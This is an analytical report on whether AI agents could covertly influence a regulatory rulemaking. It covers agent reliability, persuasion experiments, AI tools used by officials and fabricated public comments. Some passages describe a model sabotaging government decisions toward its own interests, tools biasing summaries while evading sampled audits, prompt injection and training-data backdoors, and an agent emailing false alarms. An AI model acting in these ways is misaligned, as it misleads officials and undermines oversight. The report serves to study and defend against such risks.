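An agent can get the same improvement by fixing its mistakes. If it errs on 5% of steps but notices and fixes four out of five errors, only 1% of steps end in failure, and the campaign's chance of success is again 67%. Agents get through long programming jobs this way, by running the program, reading the error message and trying again.

Repair doesn't work when an error is public or irreversible. An agent can correct a wrong emissions figure in a draft, but once the figure is in the public record, opponents can quote it, and a correction draws attention to it. If the agent misses the comment deadline, the company may lose the right to raise an objection in court. An email from a persona to an official can't be recalled, and a second email explaining it gives the official another reason for suspicion. If errors can't be repaired in ten of the 40 steps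 but can be in the other 30, the chance of success falls from 67% to 44% (0.95^10 × 0.99^30).

The agent also has to notice the error, and an official who has stopped trusting a correspondent may just stop replying.

The arithmetic is a little too pessimistic in one respect, because real campaigns survive some failed steps. It also treats errors as independent. An agent that misunderstands the statute in month 1 may get a dozen later steps wrong for the same reason. For a given error rate, such clustering makes a flawless campaign more likely but makes the bad campaigns worse. They would also be harder to rescue, because the agent would check its work against the same misunderstanding.

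A person could review the ten irreversible steps, which would take perhaps only a few days of work. If the reviewer catches four out of five errors, the chance of success goes back up to 67%. A few employees supervising many agents is therefore a more realistic threat than agents working alone, although every employee who knows about the campaign is a potential witness.

### What agents have done in long runs

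Of the common tests, simulated businesses most closely resemble a campaign because early decisions have delayed consequences. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that sellers' choices affect their stock and cash long afterwards. The best-known simulation is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which an agent runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and emailing suppliers.

One early failure shows how a single factual error can ruin a long run. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, emailed an "executive team" about a critical failure and sent formal notice that the business was closing. When the simulation kept charging fees, it sent urgent complaints about unauthorised charges. Each email made some sense if the previous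 one was right. In a real campaign, such emails would have gone to people outside the company.

That model is long out of date, but its successors still have trouble with this kind of work. Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a full year and adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent, according to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, performed disappointingly on Vending-Bench despite leading a major general ranking of models. Andon Labs, which runs the test, found that the model paid 40% more for its stock, avoided bulk orders and struggled with memory. It also treated customer complaints and supplier failures as traps set by the testers.

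This result is hard to interpret. The model was right that it was in a test, and it might negotiate harder with a real supplier. Mowshowitz also thinks the simulation's negotiations must be odd if an agent can overpay by 40%. Still, an agent that sees traps everywhere would respond poorly to an agency engineer who asks an honest question about installation times.

Agents do far better when software can check their work as they go. In 30 hours, a team of 1,000 agents using Fable 5.2 wrote a complete, computer-verifiable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a project that took up to 30,000 agent-hours. The checker rejects any invalid step, so one agent's mistake can't go unnoticed and undermine the others' work. An 18-month campaign might involve less total work, but no such checker exists for conversations with officials.

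Results on research tasks fall somewhere in between. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model with looser safeguards, on an internal set of tasks that each represented about a month of unpublished academic work. It reported that the model solved a clear majority of them, according to Mowshowitz's review of the system card. Anthropic also reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in an exercise with biologists, where the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations. An agency scientist would probably spot the same faults in a comment on an emissions limit.

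Agents have mostly fallen short on open-ended work. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on some of its own real work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. But Faisal notes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

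### Does skill at software carry over to politics?

No study has measured a time horizon for political work, so predictions that agents will soon manage a campaign are based mainly on evidence from software, mathematics and research.

There is a reasonable case for extrapolating from software to political work. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest software time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and judged within two months that her forecasts were much too conservative. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, from different starting levels. If political work follows the same trend, a lower starting point only delays progress. At a doubling every four months, a hundredfold gap would close in a little over two years. Keeping notes, following a calendar and revising a plan are also general skills, so a model that learned them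 by debugging software could use them to follow a rulemaking.

Critics reply that the trend describes an unusual kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. Lee (2026) argues in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that real tasks often depend on other people, that the goal may shift along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the tasks test the skills that AI companies train for, so high scores are unlikely to generalise. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar, as it plainly is for a covert campaign. METR itself reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

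Using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's AI use, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. This is partly because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert might be up to ten times faster. Naam also adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for vague or impossible requests.

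This changes the 40-step calculation a good deal. On the constant-hazard model, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes means a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Agents would reach 95% success only on steps that take an expert less than four minutes, compared with three hours under METR's week-long horizon. A technical comment takes an expert far longer than four minutes, so if Naam's figures carried over to political work, the agents would need constant supervision.

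The gap might persist because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Code that a model writes can be scored in seconds, but a rulemaking produces one result after 18 months, and that result depends on much besides the campaign. If a good campaign raises the chance of a weaker limit from 30% to 40%, a developer would need roughly 350 rulemakings with the campaign and 350 without it to detect the effect reliably. Developers can't train a model that way. They could use simulated officials instead, but a model might learn to exploit the quirks of the simulation.

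Dealing with people adds another difficulty. Unlike a compiler, which handles every attempt the same way, an official remembers earlier attempts and may tell a colleague about them.

The critics' argument is weaker for much of the technical work, because software can check whether a citation exists, whether a cost model adds up and whether a filing meets its deadline. This work is also the most promising way to influence a rule, and it is usually legal to do in the open. The personal and deceptive parts of the campaign have the slowest feedback and involve the people least likely to forgive mistakes. Progress in software is therefore better evidence that agents will become good regulatory analysts than that they will become good covert operatives, though the manufacturer might gain more from the analysts.

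Several kinds of evidence could settle the question. Zhao proposes cutting the same task off at several lengths, running each version repeatedly, and adding deliberate errors to some runs. This would show whether agents recover from mistakes or compound them. Developers' simulated influence campaigns test some of the relevant skills, though usually over much shorter periods than a rulemaking takes.

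The most direct test would be a real but open campaign. A trade association or an environmental group could let agents run its work on a rule for a year, with officials' knowledge, while a human team did the same job on a similar rule. Former officials could then read both sets of records without knowing which was which, and count broken promises, contradictions, missed changes of direction and errors caught before anything went out. The final decision would reveal little, for the statistical reason above.

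Repeating this with successive models would test whether progress on software tasks carries over to political work. If the software horizon grew eightfold over a year and the agents still broke as many promises, the critics would be largely right about political work. If the errors fell as fast as the horizon grew, a hundredfold gap would be little reason for reassurance.

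## Persuading officials and reaching the AI tools they use

Much of a lobbyist's job is reading and writing, so it was an obvious early test for language models. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) gave an OpenAI model the summary of a bill in the US Congress and a company's description of its business, and asked whether the bill might matter to the company. When the answer was yes, the model drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes.

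The model judged 485 pairs of bills and companies and got 75.1% right. Answering "no" every time would have scored 70.9%, so the model got only about 20 more pairs right. OpenAI's previous model scored 52.2%. The letters were also poor at first. In a letter for Alkermes, a drug company, the model endorsed a bill that would have required Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, to negotiate drug prices. Nay then reminded the model that the company wanted profits and told it to justify its requests on broader grounds. In its next letter, the model asked Medicare to consider what drugs cost to develop, make and market.

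That instruction hid the client's motive, but the letter still named the client. *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024) went further. One model drafted amendments that would quietly benefit a company, and a second model tried to identify the company.

This kind of work is now routine. Policy-tracking services such as FiscalNote and Quorum sell AI tools that find and summarise bills for their clients. Political campaigns reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The manufacturer's agents could certainly write good letters, but it is much less clear whether the letters would change an official's mind.

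### A reply is not a vote

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators would answer letters written by AI. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. The researchers used these letters to have GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, write more. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators and compared the reply rates.

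Overall, legislators answered the AI letters about two percentage points less often. The rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy. On education, legislators answered the AI letters slightly more often, though the difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, they answered the AI letters about four points less often. Some letters contained mistakes that revealed they were AI-written, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" introduced herself as a single father. Current models rarely make that kind of mistake, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

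A reply shows that somebody in the office thought a letter worth answering. The legislator may never have seen the letter, and the reply may have been a polite refusal. Kreps and Kriner didn't measure what legislators believed or how they voted. GPT-3's letters got replies nearly as often as the students' letters did, but it's possible that neither had any effect on votes.

The experiment is an even weaker guide to agency staff, who have no constituents to keep happy.

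### Experiments on changing minds

Experiments on the public have measured persuasion more directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults had text conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the changes with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade.

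Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

A small, freely downloadable model became about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o when the researchers trained a second model to pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine.

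Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but another version of GPT-4o became less accurate when the researchers told it to rely on facts, falling from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making the models more persuasive, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more convincing.

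Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found similar results for elections in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*. They had models argue for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They found that the models shifted people's preferences by more than video adverts typically do, and that about a third of the effect lasted for over a month. People who initially opposed the candidate moved most, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, and talking about policies worked better than talking about personality. Nature Asia (2025) reports that models that backed right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

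In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared how persuasive AI and skilled people were in almost 19,000 conversations. AI moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with five for ordinary online workers, seven for professional canvassers, and eight for elite debaters, including four world champions. Eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, did not significantly improve their results. In a separate test with real money, AI raised donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as canvassers did.

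When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind looked specifically for manipulation. It recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, of whom 3,603 considered a public policy. Some read cards that favoured one side, and others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. The model was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in half of its conversations and not to deceive in the other half.

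Telling the model to manipulate people raised the share of its policy messages that used manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but made it little more persuasive. Of the participants who started on the opposing side, 31% switched after reading the cards, 46% after talking to the model given only a goal, and about 49% after talking to the one told to manipulate. The difference between the last two figures is not statistically significant. Talking to the model also made people more likely to sign a petition (39% to 40%, compared with 34% for the cards). Donations rose slightly, but that could have been chance.

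Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. For a company trying to weaken a technical rule, dense, mostly accurate arguments seem more effective than emotional pressure and are easier to defend if the correspondence becomes public.

### Would officials respond like the public?

The participants in these experiments were volunteers who heard one side of an argument. In the election experiments, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out. Results also varied with the subject. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini was far more persuasive than the cards on investments, but often no better and sometimes worse on health supplements. Given that variation, results from members of the public may not apply to agency engineers.

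Expertise probably helps officials resist AI persuasion. In the 2026 study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This drop is modest, and it is in AI's lead over humans, not its total effect. But an official who has spent a year on one emissions limit knows far more about the issue than the better-informed people in an online sample.

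Officials also hear opposing arguments. A staff engineer who finds the manufacturer's case convincing still has to defend it to colleagues and agency lawyers and answer an environmental group's comments. The experiments measured how much people changed their views when nobody argued back, so they don't account for the opposition that limits ordinary lobbying.

AI's advantage over people may shrink in a rulemaking too, because it came mainly from speed. The models sent messages of almost 300 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. An AI posing as a busy retired engineer would need similar limits in any live exchange. Speed also matters less in a formal comment, because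 a human consultant has weeks to collect facts. AI's remaining advantage would be mostly its lower price.

The fading of the effect also matters, because the rule takes 18 months. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one official decides the matter, and she recommends a weaker limit if her support for it is above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The company doesn't know her level of support, but its estimate follows a normal distribution with a mean of 39.5 and a standard deviation of 20, so the chance of a favourable recommendation is 30%. If she reacted like the public in the 2026 study, that chance would rise to 55% straight after a conversation with AI, then fall to 33% several months later.

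The company would therefore want to reach her just before she decides. Or it could persuade one of her staff early on and hope that the argument goes into a memo, which doesn't fade. With the second approach, it would have to persuade someone only once, and much of an agency's work is writing such memos.

Officials could also be easier to influence than the public because they deal mostly in text, want detailed evidence, and are short of time. Participants in the 2026 study were very poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Agency staff can check claims properly, but if each one takes 20 minutes, checking 37 takes about 12 hours. They might check the five that matter most and trust the rest.

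The effect on officials is probably well below the 13 points measured in the public, especially for experts who hear from both sides. A better experiment would give agency analysts a mock rule with comments from each side, vary whether AI or human consultants wrote one side's case, and compare the analysts' recommendations a few months later.

### The AI tools that officials use

An official's own AI assistant avoids several of these obstacles. It doesn't have to pretend to be human, and the official starts the conversation, has a reason to continue it, and expects long answers full of facts. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuasive conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. But an analyst might spend an afternoon asking a model to explain a technical report.

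Governments are starting to use AI at several stages of rulemaking. The British government has built a tool called Consult that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. The Scottish Government used it in 2025 for a consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The US Department of Transportation has presented its staff with plans to draft rules using AI. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic expected major governments to make substantial use of Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time.

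A biased tool could affect a rule at each stage without stating anything false. When summarising comments, it could describe the manufacturer's installation data in detail and reduce the residents' medical evidence to "general health concerns". When researching, it could find the studies with high cost estimates first. When drafting, it could suggest a five-year deadline as the standard wording, so that anyone who wanted three years would have to argue for a change. An official who reads only the output is unlikely to notice what is missing.

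The vendor has the most control over a tool, because it trains the model and usually writes its standing instructions. It may also have a stake in the outcome, most obviously when an agency uses an AI company's model to analyse comments on AI regulation. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that vendors could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. An employee of the vendor, or a contractor who maintains the agency's system, might secretly alter the model's behaviour in a similar way. The manufacturer has no such access, so it would have to recruit an insider.

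Outsiders can also try to influence a tool through the material it reads. A submitted document may contain text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. Someone could also plant material in a future model's training data to try to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. Backdoors worry security researchers because ordinary tests may never trigger them. But they don't suit the manufacturer very well, because the company would have to act before the model was trained and guess which model the agency would eventually use.

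Anyone can also gain an advantage without tampering with the AI tool. If staff mostly read AI summaries, companies will learn to write comments that summarise well, with a clear request at the top and evidence that can be shortened without losing its point. Residents who send in a long personal account would lose influence.

An agency is more likely to notice that a tool is biased if the tool distorts many summaries rather than a few. Suppose a tool summarises 2,000 comments and staff compare 60 of the summaries, chosen at random, with the originals. If the tool distorts 5% of its summaries, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one distorted summary. If it distorts only the summaries of the five strongest comments against the manufacturer, the chance is 14%. Staff would then still have to recognise that the distortion was not an ordinary mistake.

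Reading the most substantial comments in full would be a better defence than a larger random sample. Running every comment through a competing vendor's model would help too, as long as the two models don't share a bias.

### When the model has aims of its own

A person is behind the bias in all of these cases. Anthropic's February report also considers the possibility that Claude itself might try to influence a government, under the heading "decision sabotage within major governments". In this scenario, officials come to rely on a model for information and ideas, and the model uses this position to steer important decisions towards its own interests, such as gaining wider access.

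Anthropic thought this would be hard to do by accident or on impulse, because steering a major decision would take many choices about what to show officials and their advisers, none blatant enough to raise concern. A model that misbehaved only occasionally would be unlikely to manage it. Anthropic had found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had the consistent goals this would require, and it treated that as the strongest reason for reassurance. It gave moderate weight to governments' caution about new technology, but little to monitoring, because it can see much less of what happens in other organisations than in its own.

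Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". That rating covers eight routes to catastrophic harm, including sabotage inside Anthropic, and the company gave no separate probability for governments. It did say that governments account for a large majority of the risk outside AI developers' own use of the models. Because the rating concerns catastrophic outcomes, it is little help in judging the chance that a model might bias a decision on an emissions limit.

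Anthropic expected Claude to behave no differently in government use than elsewhere, but had only "a few very lightweight assessments" to support this. It also could not fully rule out a backdoor planted by an adversary, though it knew of no successful case and thought success unlikely. Such an attack would be misuse, even if officials thought the model was pursuing its own aims.

Some of the reassurance has probably weakened since February. Anthropic expected governments to be cautious partly because AI was not known for being highly reliable, and that reputation may improve as models do. It also said that, without further investigation, a significant gain in reasoning ability could undermine its conclusions, and it has since released several stronger models.

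## Fabricated public comments and constituent messages

The manufacturer could try to convince an official that the public is on its side, rather than win her over with arguments. Officials have few ways to find out what ordinary people think about an emissions limit, so much of what they know comes from the people who write in.

### What officials learn from comments

A single accurate comment can be enough to point out a problem, such as a plant where the new equipment won't fit. Mary Nichols, who led the California Air Resources Board for 17 years, writes in the Los Angeles Times that the board often heard from people and businesses worried about the cost of a rule, and tried to make its rules cheaper and simpler in response.

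Comments can also show how many people like or dislike a proposal. This matters more to legislators and to local boards with elected members than to a federal agency, which has to defend its reasons in court. British consultations often ask people whether they agree with a proposal, and the government publishes the percentages. In the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), officials also judged the strength of the themes in organisations' written answers by counting how often each came up. Enough fake answers could therefore distort a summary of the arguments as well as the percentages.

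The effect of fabricated comments also depends on how many comments an agency usually gets. A national dispute can attract millions, but a local agency may get fewer than ten on a typical item. Large plants need permits under the Clean Air Act, and every permit decision is open to public comment. Michaels (2026) writes in *Ask a Scientist* that state, regional and local agencies largely run this process, and that the public's influence varies greatly from place to place. For the manufacturer, a flood of letters might have little effect on a federal rule but a large effect on a local permit.

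### The Southern California air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. After nearly two years of work, it proposed two rules to move homes from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. Under the rules, heat pumps were to make up 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

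Before Southern California's air board voted on pollution rules in June 2025, it received more than 20,000 emails against them, sent through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that sells software for advocacy campaigns. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee. The Los Angeles Times article *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* traced the emails to CiviClick through public records.

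The campaign's organiser, public affairs consultant Matt Klink, took credit for it in a sponsored magazine article that August, but he did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for it. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. This connection does not prove that the gas company paid for the campaign.

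The emails made the district's staff suspicious, so they contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Only five replied. Two confirmed sending a message, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample of all the senders, the share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, since people who are alarmed to find their name on a letter may be more likely to reply. The check suggests that some emails were unauthorised, but it can't establish whether the number was a few hundred or most of them. The district also considered the result inconclusive. An estimate accurate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 replies, which at the same response rate would mean contacting about 3,400 people.

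Staff also noticed an email thanking the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, and several messages that came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The shared address might have an innocent explanation, such as software that forwards messages for its users.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says AI did not write these letters, though the company offers AI writing tools and clients use them in other campaigns. He suggested that the three people might have forgotten about their messages. He said CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates, which works out at about one message for every 25 people contacted. He declined to explain how the company had found these people or produced the letters, citing confidentiality agreements. Klink replied that the district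 had done a poor job of explaining the costs, and that his campaign had made it easy for residents to raise their concerns.

Even if Clevinger is right about AI, the letters could still be unauthorised, because forging a letter doesn't require AI. Klink also said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and met its targets early in both rounds of outreach. A contractor that has promised a certain number of messages has less reason to check that each one is real.

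People disagree about whether the emails changed the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it. Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* quotes Klink as saying that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but Klink was promoting his own work. He later described a much broader campaign, with opposition from almost 40 local governments, almost 100 business and community groups and a Democratic candidate for governor. The gas company and its allies had also spent months encouraging mayors to object. Janet Nguyen, a board member who voted against the rules, said they would unfairly raise the cost of appliances.

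One opponent switching sides would only have tied the vote, so two probably had to switch for the rules to pass. The emails may have helped defeat the rules by making the mayors' objections look popular, but there is no public evidence that they changed any member's vote.

Environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers joined the call in March 2026. Takemura found that no formal investigation had begun by that month. Groups that had supported the rules also put the comments in a searchable online database, Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed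 in your name?*, which lists another firm, Swing Strategies, as a major bulk sender alongside CiviClick.

The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) describes SB 1159, a bill the state legislature passed in August. It would ban anyone from knowingly using AI to make it falsely appear that a real person had contacted an agency. It also specifies that agencies don't have to treat AI messages as if they came from people. If Clevinger is right that AI did not write the letters, the ban might not have covered the campaign that prompted it.

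### Similar complaints elsewhere

The San Francisco Chronicle reported a similar campaign against air-quality rules in the Bay Area. Ten people said they had never written the letters sent in their names. The campaign used Speak4, a platform that advertises AI-written letters, but the business group behind the campaign denied using AI. Nichols writes that the campaign involved dozens of comments, so these ten denials are much stronger evidence than the three among 20,000 emails.

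She identifies the group as the Common Sense Coalition, a project of a business association whose members include Chevron and Phillips 66. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that Chevron gave the group $150,000. Regulators have since recommended delaying the rules, which would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes, and the group has claimed victory. The donation doesn't show that Chevron knew about the letters, and the regulators may have had other reasons for the delay. Still, a delay is one of the outcomes the manufacturer wants.

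In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the people named as senders had not sent them. CiviClick was involved in that campaign too.

New Mexico's attorney general found that a "substantial share" of the public comments on an air-quality permit for a data centre called Project Jupiter raised concerns (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*). One Albuquerque resident said that someone had submitted comments supporting the project in her name without her knowledge. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in some American communities have also received large numbers of apparently fake messages against renewable energy.

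### The British consultation on disposable vapes

The clearest numbers come from Britain, where the government held a public consultation in late 2023 on new smoking and vaping restrictions. Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined the consultation in a study published in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, using the government's published reports and data they obtained from the health department through a freedom of information request.

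In a UK consultation on disposable vapes, the department received 118,756 responses and classified 90,835 (76%) as coming from bots. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), all but two of the bot responses answered only three questions, and over 99.9% opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Including them would have made 81.3% of respondents appear to oppose the restrictions, when 79.6% of the remaining respondents supported them.

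The department looked for responses that didn't fit the route a person takes through the online form. Many were identical and arrived in rapid succession from a few internet addresses. The department has not disclosed its exact methods. It refused the researchers' first request for all the responses because of the cost, and later withheld technical data that might have allowed an independent check.

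The campaign failed. The department removed the bot responses before analysing the rest, and a ban on disposable vapes took effect in June 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*. Nobody knows who was responsible. Maani and Gilmore say the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign and resembles earlier efforts by the tobacco industry, but one person with a simple program could probably have produced it.

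The Guardian called the senders AI bots, but the study doesn't identify the technology used. The fake responses consisted only of ticked boxes, so there was no text for a language model to write.

Maani and Gilmore describe this as apparently the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation, and the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) repeats that description. But in a very similar case in 2018, a single bot sent at least 255,000 comments about flavoured vapes to the US Food and Drug Administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products*, which relied on a report by the website Regulator Watch. Those comments opposed vaping, so if the report is right, fake comments don't only come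 from people defending an industry.

### What people could already do without AI

The largest known case also predates modern AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General's 2021 report, *Fake Comments*, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

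Broadband companies funded a $4.2 million campaign to show public support for repealing net neutrality, and it produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with rewards such as gift cards. Several firms made up people's consent, and one used personal details stolen in a data breach. The investigation didn't find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, although the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay more than $4 million in penalties. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names.

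The FCC repealed the rules anyway, in a 3–2 vote. Ryan Singel of Stanford University examined about 800,000 comments that were not form letters or copies, and found that 99.7% opposed the repeal. The commission evidently did not follow the count of original comments, and probably would have voted the same way without the fake ones. Singel could treat unusual wording as a sign that a real person had written a comment, but that is no longer safe because AI can word each fake comment differently.

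Older software could vary the wording of form letters, but only crudely. A template with ten phrases, each with four alternatives, can produce 4^10, or about a million, different letters. But each alternative appears in about a quarter of them, so an analyst who counts phrases will quickly find the template. In 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao found about 1.3 million comments supporting the repeal of net neutrality rules that followed this sort of pattern. A language model can write every letter from scratch, with a different argument, structure and tone.

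In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, tested whether a language model could fabricate public comments. Idaho had asked the federal government to let it impose a work requirement on some people in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for low-income Americans. Weiss trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on past comments about similar proposals and had a program submit 1,001 of the model's comments to the government's website. They made up more than half of all comments on the proposal. He then told the agency and withdrew them. When he asked people to tell the machine-written comments from human ones, they did no better than guessing. GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards, so producing convincing text has not been a serious obstacle to fabricating comments for years.

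AI also makes it cheaper to tailor letters. For the manufacturer, a model could write as a plant worker worried about layoffs or a pensioner worried about local taxes. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, it could write 20,000 letters averaging 200 words for under $100. But at 50 cents per comment, the broadband campaign would have paid only $10,000 for the same number, so the saving would hardly matter to the manufacturer.

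Names to put on the comments are harder to obtain than the text. The dubious comments in California and New Mexico came to light largely because real people denied sending them, and comments written by AI could be exposed the same way. A campaign could avoid this by inventing the commenters, but an agency may be able to check whether they live where they claim to.

People can also mislead a consultation by recruiting real supporters. Ireland's health department received complaints that a vaping company had offered customers vouchers and discounts for responding to a consultation, according to The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024). Some complainants said shop staff had submitted answers for them without showing them the answers first. SEATCA's *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* reports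 that more than a quarter of individual vape users' submissions to an Australian consultation contained text from an industry campaign. Many of those users may have fully agreed with the text they submitted.

The most important ability agents add may be keeping a correspondence going. When the commissioners in North Carolina wrote back, their replies reached confused residents. An agent running a persona could instead answer an official's questions and send a new letter when the proposal changed. None of the real cases here shows this, and each reply would also give the official more to check.

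Agents might also make smaller campaigns more effective. The Southern California district became suspicious partly because 20,000 emails was an unusual number. On an item that normally gets fewer than ten comments, 50 convincing letters would still look like strong opposition, and staff would have less reason to investigate.

### Checking comments without shutting people out

Most successful checks have relied on how messages arrived and whose names were on them, which still works when AI writes the text. A health survey about a fire in California, *A Community-Based Assessment of Attitudes, Health Impacts and Protective Actions*, received bot responses whose written answers made sense, so the researchers looked for other signs, such as many surveys starting at the same moment. Another team closed its survey of people with long COVID within 24 hours of a surge of bot responses, but still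 had thousands of responses to sort through. *Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses* describes how the team reviewed names, email addresses and completion times by hand, then wrote software to apply the same checks.

A small agency may not have staff who can do this, and even a good filter can leave a misleading count. Suppose a proposal attracts 1,000 real comments and 20,000 fake ones. An identity check that stops 95% of the fakes but also deters 20% of the real commenters would leave 800 real comments and 1,000 fake ones.

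A filter that catches most bot responses can still leave a misleading result. In the British case, the public would have appeared evenly split on disposable vapes if the filter had missed about 16,500 of the bot responses, fewer than one in five.

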